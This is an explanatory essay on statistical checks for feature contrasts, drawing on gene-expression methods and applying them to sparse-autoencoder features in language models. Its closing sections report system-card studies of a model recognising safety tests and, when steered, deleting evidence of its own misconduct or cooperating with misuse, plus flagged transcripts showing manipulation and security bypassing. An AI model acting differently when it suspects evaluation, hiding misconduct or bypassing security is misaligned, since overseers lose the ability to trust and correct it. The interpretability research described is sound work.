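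A peak in the middle or on the right of a p-value histogram can mean that the test assumes the wrong distribution. *An end to end workflow for differential gene expression using Affymetrix microarrays* suggests that the cause could also be a batch or other grouping missing from the design matrix, and recommends adding it and repeating the analysis. Correlated features also cause peaks, because near-copies have similar p-values. Breheny and colleagues found a striking excess of p-values near 0.9 in one experiment. When they shuffled the samples, they saw that peaks of that size were common with genes so strongly correlated.

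Rare features also produce peaks in the plot of p-values. Features that fire on exactly three independent documents can only have a p-value of 0.25 or 1, so thousands of them create two spikes. For this reason, *RNA-Seq workflow* advises leaving genes with very low counts out of the plot.

P-value histograms in published work often have odd shapes. *A field-wide assessment of differential expression profiling by high-throughput sequencing* classified 4,616 histograms and found that 25% had the expected peak near zero on a flat background. Only 17 histograms were flat throughout. Rare genes and correlation may explain some of the others, but probably not most of them.

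A p-value histogram that looks as expected doesn't prove that the analysis is sound. Suppose every feature has a correlation of 0.1 within websites and none truly differs. A test that treats documents as independent will give about 42% of the features a p-value below 0.05. The histogram will slope down smoothly from a tall first bar, as it would if many features truly differed. Shuffling whole websites would reveal this problem, but it wouldn't reveal a confound, which also produces a peak near zero.

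The second plot, which shows each feature's log fold change against its average level, can sometimes reveal a confound. In a clean comparison, most points lie around zero, with a wide scatter among rare features and a narrow one among common features. If most points lie above or below zero instead, that suggests a general cause such as length. Under maximum pooling, length produces a recognisable curve that bends towards zero from left to right, because the firing ratio is furthest from 1 for the rarest features.

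### False positives in shuffled patient data

Widely used software can fail when its assumptions don't hold. Li, Ge and colleagues (2022), in *Exaggerated false positives by popular differential expression methods*, tested DESeq2 and edgeR on 13 datasets with between 100 and 1,376 human samples. One dataset had 51 samples taken before a cancer treatment and 58 taken during it. DESeq2 flagged 144 genes as differentially expressed and edgeR flagged 319, with only 36 in common.

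Li and colleagues then shuffled the "before" and "during" labels 1,000 times. DESeq2 flagged more genes than it had in the real data in 85% of the shuffled datasets, and edgeR did so in 79%. Of the 319 genes that edgeR had flagged in the real data, it also flagged 194 in at least half of the shuffled datasets. Genes with larger fold changes were more likely to be false positives, so ranking by effect size would not have helped.

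Love and colleagues had run a similar check when they introduced DESeq2, comparing random groups of five people 30 times, and found no such problem, but they looked at the share of p-values below 0.01. A gene usually needs a much smaller p-value to pass a false discovery rate correction, and a test can produce the right share of p-values below 0.01 but far too many around one in a million. The larger groups in the later study may also have mattered. Anyone who checks a feature pipeline on random groups should therefore count the features that pass the correction.

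Li and colleagues blamed outliers, meaning a few samples with counts far higher than the negative binomial model allows. They recommended the Wilcoxon rank test for large samples because it uses only the order of the values. Two groups of researchers replied.

Yang, Zhang and Chen (2024), in *Winsorization greatly reduces false positives by popular differential expression methods*, capped each gene's highest values before running edgeR and DESeq2. When they replaced values above the 93rd percentile with the value at that percentile, the average number of false positives fell by 99.8% for edgeR and 98.2% for DESeq2. Only edgeR came close to the intended error rate.

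*Neglecting the impact of normalization in semi-synthetic RNA-seq data simulations* (Hejblum, Ba and colleagues, 2024) criticises a second experiment in the original study, in which Li and colleagues compared how many real differences each method could find. They left some genes unshuffled to serve as true differences and shuffled the counts of all the others between samples. Shuffling could move a high count from a deeply sequenced sample to a shallow one, and adjusting for depth turned it into an apparent difference. The Wilcoxon test looked better partly because it was the only method run without that adjustment. When the adjustment was applied, the Wilcoxon test also exceeded the intended error rate.

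Ge, Li and colleagues (2024) accepted this criticism in *Response to "Neglecting normalization impact in semi-synthetic RNA-seq data simulation"*. It doesn't apply to their first experiment, in which they shuffled whole samples. They also simulated negative binomial data without outliers, and both packages still exceeded the intended rate, with or without capping. They suspect that errors in estimating dispersion are part of the cause. So the original warning is still well supported, but outliers explain only part of the problem.

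In a feature comparison, the outliers would be sources like the one novel that contained every use of "Matilda" in the male authors' texts. Counting documents limits their influence, because a website with 50 documents can add at most 50 to the count. Counting tokens or summing activations sets no such limit.

The Wilcoxon test is a sensible default when there are many sources and the design is simple, but it can't include a column for format, and it needs enough sources to reach very small p-values. With 11 websites per dataset, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is about 0.000003, which is above the Bonferroni threshold for 65,536 features. With 12, it falls just below that threshold.

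### The EpiBERT study

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Causal, Lineage-Specific Context Features in Chromatin Foundation Models* (2026) uses a feature contrast close to this practice. The researchers tested whether EpiBERT, a model that takes in DNA sequence and measurements of which stretches of DNA are accessible in a cell, internally distinguishes cells grown in a laboratory from cells in living tissue. They trained SAEs on different layers and scored each feature with a t-statistic, which they call the Context Divergence Score.

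The data covered six matched conditions from blood, liver and lymph. Matching is a strength because if one group had been mostly liver and the other mostly blood, liver features would have topped the list. After a Bonferroni correction, 57 features differed significantly in an early layer and 215 in a late one.

The study concludes that information about context concentrates in later layers, but the number of significant features is an indirect measure of that. That number also depends on how noisy each layer's activations are and on whether the SAE represents the same information with one feature or five.

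The p-values depend on what counts as one observation. The six matched conditions cover three cell types, so they probably form three pairs, each with one laboratory sample type and one tissue type. For a claim about laboratory cells and living tissue in general, each pair is one observation. A test that swaps the labels within pairs then has only eight possible outcomes, so no feature could have a one-sided p-value below 1/8. Hundreds of features passed a Bonferroni correction, so the test almost certainly counted many stretches of DNA within each condition as separate observations. The result can support a claim about these six conditions, but not yet one about laboratory cells in general.

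Besides ranking the features, the researchers compared the selected ones with known biology, among other checks. Some matched proteins that control genes in the relevant cell type, such as HNF4A in liver and PAX5 in lymph cells. There is no comparable body of established knowledge for checking contrasts in text.

### Where the analogy breaks down

Because a gene is the same in every laboratory, biologists can combine studies, reuse lists of stable control genes, and confirm a result with a different measuring technique. A feature is specific to one SAE, so researchers would need to rebuild a list of control features or a catalogue of feature groups for each new SAE. To confirm a result in another SAE, they would first need to match features between the two, which can fail when a feature splits into several.

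Activations also differ from molecule counts in the source of their chance variation. Sequencing the same sample twice gives slightly different counts, and the Poisson part of the statistical model describes that noise. Running a text through a neural network twice gives the same activations, apart from rounding, so their chance variation comes from which texts the researcher happened to collect.

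Entering activations into software designed for counts is risky because the scale of an activation is arbitrary, while the scale of a count determines how much evidence it provides. Under a Poisson model, totals of 30 and 20 differ by 1.4 standard errors. Multiplying every activation by ten changes the totals to 300 and 200, and the same data then appear to differ by 4.5 standard errors. The current version of edgeR accepts fractions, so it would not reject activations. The extra factor in its variance would absorb some of this error, but converting activations to firing counts avoids it.

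Zeros also have different causes in the two kinds of data. In single-cell data, a zero can mean that sequencing missed a molecule that was present. An SAE feature can be zero because a more specific feature absorbed the concept, even though the measurement missed nothing. No statistical model of zeros can recover the concept from the original feature's values alone.

The biggest practical difference is that samples are usually easier to get in interpretability than in biology. Much of the theory behind DESeq2 and edgeR exists because biologists often have only two or three samples per condition, but someone comparing two chatbots can write 500 more prompts. With that many independent prompts, a simple permutation test needs fewer assumptions and loses little power. Researchers can also rewrite the same document in another format, while biologists can't sample the same patient without the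 disease. Shrinkage is more useful when independent sources are expensive, as fine-tuned models are.

Researchers have tried only some of these steps on SAE features, including Carlson's bootstrap and placebo test, the held-out tests of Movva and colleagues, and the EpiBERT study's t-statistic with a Bonferroni correction. Beta-binomial models with shrunken dispersions, voom-style weights, minimum-difference tests and camera are still only proposals for features. They have a good record with genes, but DESeq2 and edgeR also had one until researchers shuffled the labels in large patient datasets and found that both methods produced too many false positives.

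The proposals would be fairly easy to test. Shuffling whole sources shows how many features a method flags when nothing differs. Planting differences, for example by adding a rhetorical question to a tenth of A's documents, shows how many real ones it finds. The dispute over shuffled counts is a good reason to change the text and rerun the model instead of editing the table of feature values. Features that compete for places or depend on length will then respond as they would to a real difference. The other documents should each get a neutral sentence of the same length, or the test will mostly measure how well the method detects longer text.

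## What must be shown before a flagged feature is named or used?

Suppose the apologies feature from the first example has passed every check so far. It fires on 12% of chatbot A's responses and 8% of chatbot B's, the gap appears again on new prompts, and other SAEs have a matching feature. A researcher might then report that A's "apology feature" is more active, and propose suppressing it so that A apologises less. The comparison supports the claim that the feature is more active in A, but not that it represents apology or that suppressing it would make A apologise less.

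| Claim | Evidence it needs | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The feature fires more often on A's responses | A sound test on independent prompts | The gap disappears on new prompts |
| The feature represents apology | Tests on apologies in other words, and on the same words without an apology | It fires on "a sorry state of affairs" but not on "that was my fault" |
| Suppressing the feature reduces apologies | An experiment that suppresses it, with random features for comparison | Suppressing random features works just as well |

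Any of these can hold without the others. A feature that responds only to the word "sorry" would differ between the chatbots, and boosting it might well make the model write "sorry" more often, even though the feature doesn't represent apology. Another feature might track apologies perfectly without affecting what the model writes next.

### Candidate features for reasoning

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, tested the second claim for reasoning. Their dataset A contained chains of thought, the steps a model writes out before answering, for either hard maths problems or general questions. Dataset B was general web text. They sampled 1,000 texts from each source, cut them to 64 tokens, used maximum pooling, and kept the 100 features with the highest Cohen's d.

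They did this in 22 configurations, covering six open models and various layers, datasets and ranking scores. In the 14 main configurations, the average d of the top 100 ranged from 0.68 to 1.04. Candidates also had to pass a Bonferroni correction and have an AUC of at least 0.6. Chance and text length are therefore unlikely to explain the differences.

The two kinds of reasoning text gave quite different lists of features. In the Gemma 3 models, the top-100 lists shared between 11 and 32 features. A feature for reasoning in general should rank high on both.

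### Inserting a few words

Ma and colleagues call a feature a genuine reasoning feature only if it meets three conditions. It must fire reliably on reasoning and much less on other text. It must not fire on other text merely because that text contains phrases typical of reasoning. Its activation must also stay about the same when someone rewords the reasoning.

They tested the second condition with token injection:

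1. Find the tokens and short phrases on which the feature is most active in the reasoning texts.
2. Insert a few of them into 500 non-reasoning texts, for example by putting three tokens at the start.
3. Compute Cohen's d between the feature's activations on these texts and on 500 texts without insertions.
4. Repeat with eight ways of inserting tokens, and keep the largest effect.

If a feature tracks reasoning, adding "wait" to a recipe shouldn't activate it. But in the main configurations, such additions activated between 45% and 90% of the candidates, with a statistically significant d of at least 0.2. The share was as low as 43% in the Gemma 2 models and reached 95% and 96% when Ma and colleagues ranked features by AUC or frequency ratio instead.

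Keeping the largest of eight effects inflates the result, but not by enough to matter here. With 500 texts on each side, the standard error of d is about 0.06, so 0.2 is more than three standard errors from zero. A feature that the insertions didn't affect would reach 0.2 less than 1% of the time, even with eight attempts.

The choice of threshold matters more. At a d of 0.2, the two sets of activations still overlap almost completely. If only effects of 0.8 or more count, the share falls to 23–66% in the main configurations and 1–8% in the Gemma 2 models. The baseline was unaltered text, so some of the effect could come from disrupting the text rather than from these particular words.

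In one configuration, the insertions raised the candidates' median activation from 26 to 69, about a third of the way to the 144 measured on real reasoning. The mean rose from 417 to 550, close to the 558 on real reasoning. A few features with very large activations dominate the mean, so it overstates how closely the insertions imitate real reasoning.

### Searching for counterexamples

Some candidates barely responded to inserted tokens. Ma and colleagues took up to 20 of these per configuration and used another model, Gemini 3 Pro, to search for counterexamples. Given the texts that activated a feature, Gemini proposed an explanation of what the feature responded to. It then wrote non-reasoning texts that fitted the explanation, each of which counted as a false positive if the activation exceeded half the feature's maximum on reasoning text. It also paraphrased reasoning that had activated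 the feature, and a paraphrase counted as a false negative if the activation stayed below 5% of that maximum. Gemini wrote five texts of each kind per round and stopped after producing three false positives and three false negatives, or after ten rounds.

One feature in Gemma 3 4B fired on an explanation of how to multiply 63 by 400 in two steps. Gemini generated the hypothesis that the feature responded to words like "separately" and "individually" in step-by-step text. The feature did fire on a passage about wrapping plates separately to pack fragile china, but not on a paraphrase about shortcuts for multiplication.

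In the main configurations, none of the 248 features tested this way met the criteria. The 126 tests in the other eight configurations had the same result.

This standard is very strict. A feature that is right on 90% of the texts Gemini writes to fool it would usually fail. With up to 50 attempts of each kind, Gemini would find at least three false positives and three false negatives about 79% of the time, if the attempts are independent.

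Most of the features were much easier to fool than that. Ma and colleagues report the number of rounds for 153 features, and about three quarters of them needed at most two. For these features, Gemini must have succeeded on at least three of ten attempts of each kind. Three features reached the limit of ten rounds.

It is harder to settle whether the counterexamples are fair. Ma and colleagues published detailed examples for one configuration. One supposedly non-reasoning text describes assembling a bookshelf by looking for pre-drilled holes to determine which board goes at the bottom. Many people would call that reasoning, in which case the feature fired correctly. One paraphrase has the opposite problem. The original describes someone thinking about which areas of AI research have been getting attention, but the paraphrase drops the thinking and just lists recent trends. Other examples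 are more convincing. A feature that had fired on a division problem about erasers did not fire on a version that still worked through the division but never used "I".

Knowing how often the procedure accepts a good feature would also help. Ma and colleagues did not run it on a concept that SAEs are known to capture well. If the procedure also rejected a feature for French text, a score of zero would be better evidence about the procedure than about reasoning.

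A feature that fails the test for "reasoning" can still be interpretable. Several of the candidates seem to respond to someone planning steps in the first person, and they could be named for that.

For most purposes, a crossed design with error rates would be more useful than a verdict. This invented example shows how often the apologies feature fires on four kinds of text:

| | Contains "sorry" | Doesn't contain "sorry" |
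|---|---|---|
| Apology | 95% | 15% |
| Not an apology | 80% | 1% |

The word "sorry" raises the firing rate by about 80 percentage points, and an apology raises it by about 15. An accurate label would therefore be "the word 'sorry', especially in apologies". The difference between the chatbots would still be real, but part of it could come from how they word their apologies.

### Why sparsity can favour simple cues

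Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect features for cues. Suppose the model's activation on reasoning text is

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

where $v_1$ is the direction for a simple cue, such as the word "wait". The vector $g$ stands for everything that varies from one piece of reasoning to the next. It has an average squared length of 1, spread evenly and at random over $k-1$ other directions. All $k$ directions are perpendicular, and the columns of $W$ contain them. The sparse code $z$ minimises

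$$\|h-Wz\|^2+\lambda\sum_i |z_i|$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the sparsity penalty. The solution moves each coordinate of $h$ towards zero by $\lambda/2$, and coordinates smaller than that become exactly zero.

Take $a=b=1$ and $\lambda=0.5$, so each coordinate loses 0.25. The cue's coordinate falls from 1 to 0.75. If the varying part is spread over 100 directions, its coordinates are typically about 0.1. Nearly all of them become zero, and the code keeps only about 0.2% of that part's squared length. With four directions instead of 100, it would keep 42%. In general, the expected squared length that survives is at most

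$$b^2\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u=\frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

which shrinks very quickly as $k$ grows.

This argument holds only if reasoning has no stable direction of its own. If a model had a single direction for "the last step was wrong", the same calculation would preserve it as easily as the direction for "wait". So the mathematics shows how a contrast could miss spread-out reasoning, but not whether reasoning in real models is spread out. Ma and colleagues present the argument as motivation for their experiments, which seems right.

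Their result also doesn't rule out features that mix a cue with some reasoning, or reasoning that many features represent together. Features outside the top 100 might do better. With the 64-token limit, a feature that detects an error made 200 tokens earlier would have had little chance to fire. Comparing chains of thought with web text changes the topic, source and style at once. Comparing sound arguments with versions whose steps are in the wrong order would have been more likely to reveal a reasoning feature.

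### Why a contrast doesn't predict the effect of a change

The third claim is about intervention. Researchers can steer a model by adding a multiple of a feature's decoder direction to the model's activations, or ablate a feature by setting its activation to zero. Many choose the feature because it scored high in a contrast.

Guo and colleagues prove that such scores do not in general determine what an intervention will do. A small example shows why. Suppose features 1 and 2 have the same activation as each other on every prompt, and the model's output equals that activation. All of these rules fit the data perfectly:

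- The output equals feature 2.
- The output equals feature 1.
- The output equals six times feature 1 minus five times feature 2.

Raising feature 1 by one unit while holding feature 2 fixed would change the output by 0, 1 or 6, depending on the case. Feature 1 correlates perfectly with the output in all three cases, so the correlation doesn't show which case holds. More prompts of the same kind won't help, for the same reason that they can't separate concept from format when the two always occur together.

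The general proof uses the same idea. Let $F(x)$ be the model's output when its activation is $x$, and let $x_1$ be the activation on one of the prompts. Choose a direction $v$ of length 1 that is perpendicular to every difference between the observed activations, and define

$$F_t(x)=F(x)+t\,v^{\top}(x-x_1)$$

The added term is zero on every observed prompt, so $F_t$ and $F$ give the same outputs there, as well as the same value for every score computed from those prompts. But steering by $\varepsilon$ along $v$ changes the output of $F_t$ by an extra $\varepsilon t$. Because $t$ can be any number, the data are compatible with a steering effect of any size in either direction.

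Such directions are easy to find when there are fewer prompts than dimensions. If a researcher takes one activation vector from each of 2,000 documents, the differences between them span at most 1,999 of the 8,192 dimensions in Llama 3.3 70B. Guo and colleagues used groups of at most eleven similar prompts, and in the median case nearly all of the steering edit lay outside the directions in which the prompts varied.

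The proof is about what someone can infer from scores alone. It doesn't show that features with high scores make bad interventions, and anyone who can run the model can measure an intervention's effect directly.

### Predicting the effect from gradients

The gradient $\nabla F$ shows how the output responds to a tiny change in each entry of the activation, and the computer can calculate it with one backward pass through the model. If an intervention adds the edit $\Delta$ to the activation, its predicted effect is

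$$\alpha=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\Delta^{\top}\nabla F\bigr]$$

averaged over prompts. Guo and colleagues compared this with a linear probe, which predicts the effect from how the output varies with the feature across prompts. They used GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, on tasks such as naming capitals and simple addition.

In one example, Gemma 2 9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" 34.9% of the time. A feature-importance method selected 39 features for this task. Ablating its top-ranked feature raised the probability only to 35.3%, while ablating the feature it ranked 23rd raised it to 40.3%, with an edit only a quarter of the size. The gradient predicted both changes fairly well. Guo and colleagues picked this example after seeing their overall results, and only from cases where the features selected by gradient were the more influential set. The example therefore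 illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

The systematic evidence comes from thousands of single-feature ablations. When an ablation had an effect, the gradient correctly predicted the effect's direction in 91% to 97% of cases, depending on the model, while the probe did so in only 17% to 35%.

Random guessing would get 50%, so the probe's result needs explaining. The probe read only the last token and predicted no change for any feature that was inactive there. Guo and colleagues counted every prediction of zero as wrong. They also tried probes that averaged over all tokens, which nearly eliminated these zeros. In this fairer comparison, the probes still did poorly, disagreeing with the gradient about the direction in roughly 16% of cases for Llama and 34% to 54% for the other models.

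Gradients reliably predict steering effects only for modest changes. Guo and colleagues tested whether gradients could identify the candidate feature with the strongest steering effect in 28 combinations of model and task. For pushes of about one standard deviation, the gradient picked the right feature in all 28. For pushes of five times the feature's maximum activation, it was right in only five, while random guessing would be right in about three. Features meant for steering that strong therefore need to be tested at that strength.

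They also chose sets of up to ten features in different ways and ablated each set on new prompts. One method used the difference in means between prompts with high and low outputs, which is the closest of these methods to a contrast. Sets chosen by gradient had a larger effect in 24 of the 28 combinations, although the average advantage was not significant after a Bonferroni correction for five such comparisons. A larger effect isn't always better, since ablation can also disrupt the answer in unwanted ways.

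Researchers can still use a contrast to describe how two datasets differ, suggest hypotheses, or find candidates for an intervention. A feature can also work as a detector without influencing the model's output, as long as it stays accurate on new texts.

### Random features as controls

Amplifying almost any direction strongly enough will change what a model does. Ma and colleagues amplified three of their top features in Gemma 3 12B, and one of them reduced accuracy on GPQA, a difficult multiple-choice science test, from 37.9% to 13.6%. This is a large drop, although they describe the effects of steering as minimal changes or degradations. Guessing among the four options would score 25%, so the model had probably stopped answering properly. The feature might matter for reasoning, or amplifying it might have disrupted the model in general.

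Random features can help to separate these explanations. The researcher applies the same intervention to randomly drawn features and checks whether the chosen feature has a larger effect. For steering, the added vectors should have equal length. For ablation, the random features should be about as active on the prompts as the chosen one, because removing a feature that never fires does nothing. The rule for permutation p-values applies here too, so a single feature chosen in advance must have a larger effect than at least 19 random features to reach a p-value of 0.05. A Bonferroni correction for ten chosen features raises this number to 199.

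Fujisawa and Kondo (2026), in *Variant-specific crosscoder features are seed-stable but not detectably task-causal*, used such a control to study fine-tuning. They compared Qwen3-4B with a version trained further on maths by reinforcement learning. They used a crosscoder, which is similar to an SAE but learns one dictionary for two models, so it can show which features belong mainly to one of them. Unlike many SAE features, the features specific to one model reappeared when they retrained the crosscoder with other seeds. But in 100 paired tests, ablating these features had no detectable task-specific effect beyond that of ablating random features of matched magnitude.

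An effect reported as "not detectable" could still be moderate. If the two ablations led to different results on 20 of 100 problems, the standard error of the difference would be about 4.5 percentage points, so an effect of five points could easily go undetected.

Fujisawa and Kondo also ran the comparison with the original model on both sides. When both sides had identical activations, none of the 12 crosscoders found any features specific to one side. When the two sides came from separate halves of the data, the crosscoders found 50 to 200 times as many one-sided features as in the real comparison, and these were about equally stable across seeds. Stability can therefore come from a consistent difference in the inputs, and is weak evidence that a feature drives the behaviour.

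### The Claude Sonnet 4.5 investigation

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 combines a feature comparison, an intervention with random controls, and a test of whether the features predict ordinary behaviour. It examines whether the model behaved well in safety tests partly because it recognised them as tests. In studies of this evaluation awareness, formatting can easily be mistaken for the concept.

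Researchers trained an SAE on an intermediate version of the model and compared its features' average activations in an early version and the final version. On a set of artificial scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave, the feature whose average activation increased most was labeled "Fake or suspicious content". For these scenarios, they measured activations only on the prompts, which were the same for both versions, so differences in the versions' responses could not explain the increase.

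The top ten for the same scenarios also included features for word fragments, colons after field names in structured data, and JavaScript code. On ordinary chat questions, the top features were mostly about chat formatting. The researchers picked out four features related to fake or artificial content because of what they seemed to mean. Choosing features this way is reasonable for finding leads, but the ranking doesn't show that evaluation awareness was the main change.

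For the intervention, they steered the final model against ten features, including those four, and against four directions derived from pairs of contrasting prompts. In 100 scenarios without steering, the model took no misaligned actions, such as deleting evidence of its own misconduct, and in more than 80% of them it said it suspected a test. All 14 interventions made it say this less often, and some led to misaligned actions in up to 8% or 9% of scenarios. Steering with ten random features at the same strength reduced the remarks about tests by less and never led to a misaligned action.

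The random controls make it much less likely that just any strong push would have produced these results. But there were only ten controls, and if 26% of all features could cause misaligned actions, there would still be about a 5% chance of drawing ten that don't.

The effect also depended on the scenario. Steering led to misaligned actions on at most a few of 50 prompts about sabotaging research, and on none in a set about financial crime. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model's good behaviour doesn't depend entirely on recognising tests.

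The right name for the concept remains uncertain. The "fake or suspicious content" feature promotes words such as "fake" and "fraud". Suppressing it might make the model less likely to suspect a test, but it might also make the model less alert to wrongdoing, which could increase misaligned actions without changing evaluation awareness. The researchers acknowledge that their directions could mix evaluation awareness with ethical behaviour, but they consider this less likely given what the features respond to.

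The last test used no steering. For each of the 100 scenarios, the researchers took ten responses from the earlier version of the model, which misbehaved more often, and checked whether the four features predicted which responses were misaligned. Among responses that didn't mention a test, the features did only slightly better than chance. They did even worse when measured on the prompts alone.

In the prompt-only test, all ten responses to a scenario have the same feature values. The test can therefore show why some scenarios lead to more misbehaviour than others, but not why the model misbehaves in three of its ten responses to the same scenario.

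A feature can therefore have a clear effect under strong steering but explain little of a model's ordinary behaviour. The researchers chose a steering strength that made the effects visible, which may be well outside the normal range. They conclude that the increase in the "fake or suspicious content" feature during training probably caused part of the improvement in behaviour. A more direct test would be to lower the feature in the final model to its level in the early version and see how much of the improvement disappears.

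### Later system cards

Anthropic has kept using parts of this approach. *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), describes a similar experiment in which steering against directions for test awareness and related concepts made the model more willing to cooperate with misuse, but had limited effects on deception and power-seeking. Steering had a similar effect on Sonnet 4.5, mostly making it more willing to go along with harmful requests.

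Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 describes a lighter check. It uses three probes derived from contrasting prompts and reports their AUC for telling test transcripts from real ones, but reports no steering. The probes could distinguish fully artificial scenarios from real use, but could not distinguish scenarios based on real sessions from those sessions. Asking the model how likely each transcript was to be a test gave a different pattern. Part of the disagreement came from the real transcripts used for comparison, because those that Sonnet 5 had not written scored higher on the probes but lower on the model's own ratings than those it had written. The card warns that the probes may encode spurious concepts.

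Some uses need much less evidence. *White-Box Interpretability*, another summary of the Mythos Preview card, reports that Anthropic flagged training transcripts on which a feature's activation reached its 99th percentile, and found cases of manipulation and of bypassing security. By definition, about 1% of transcripts reach that level for any feature, whether or not anything is wrong. But if someone reads each flagged transcript before drawing a conclusion, a wrong label mainly wastes reading time.
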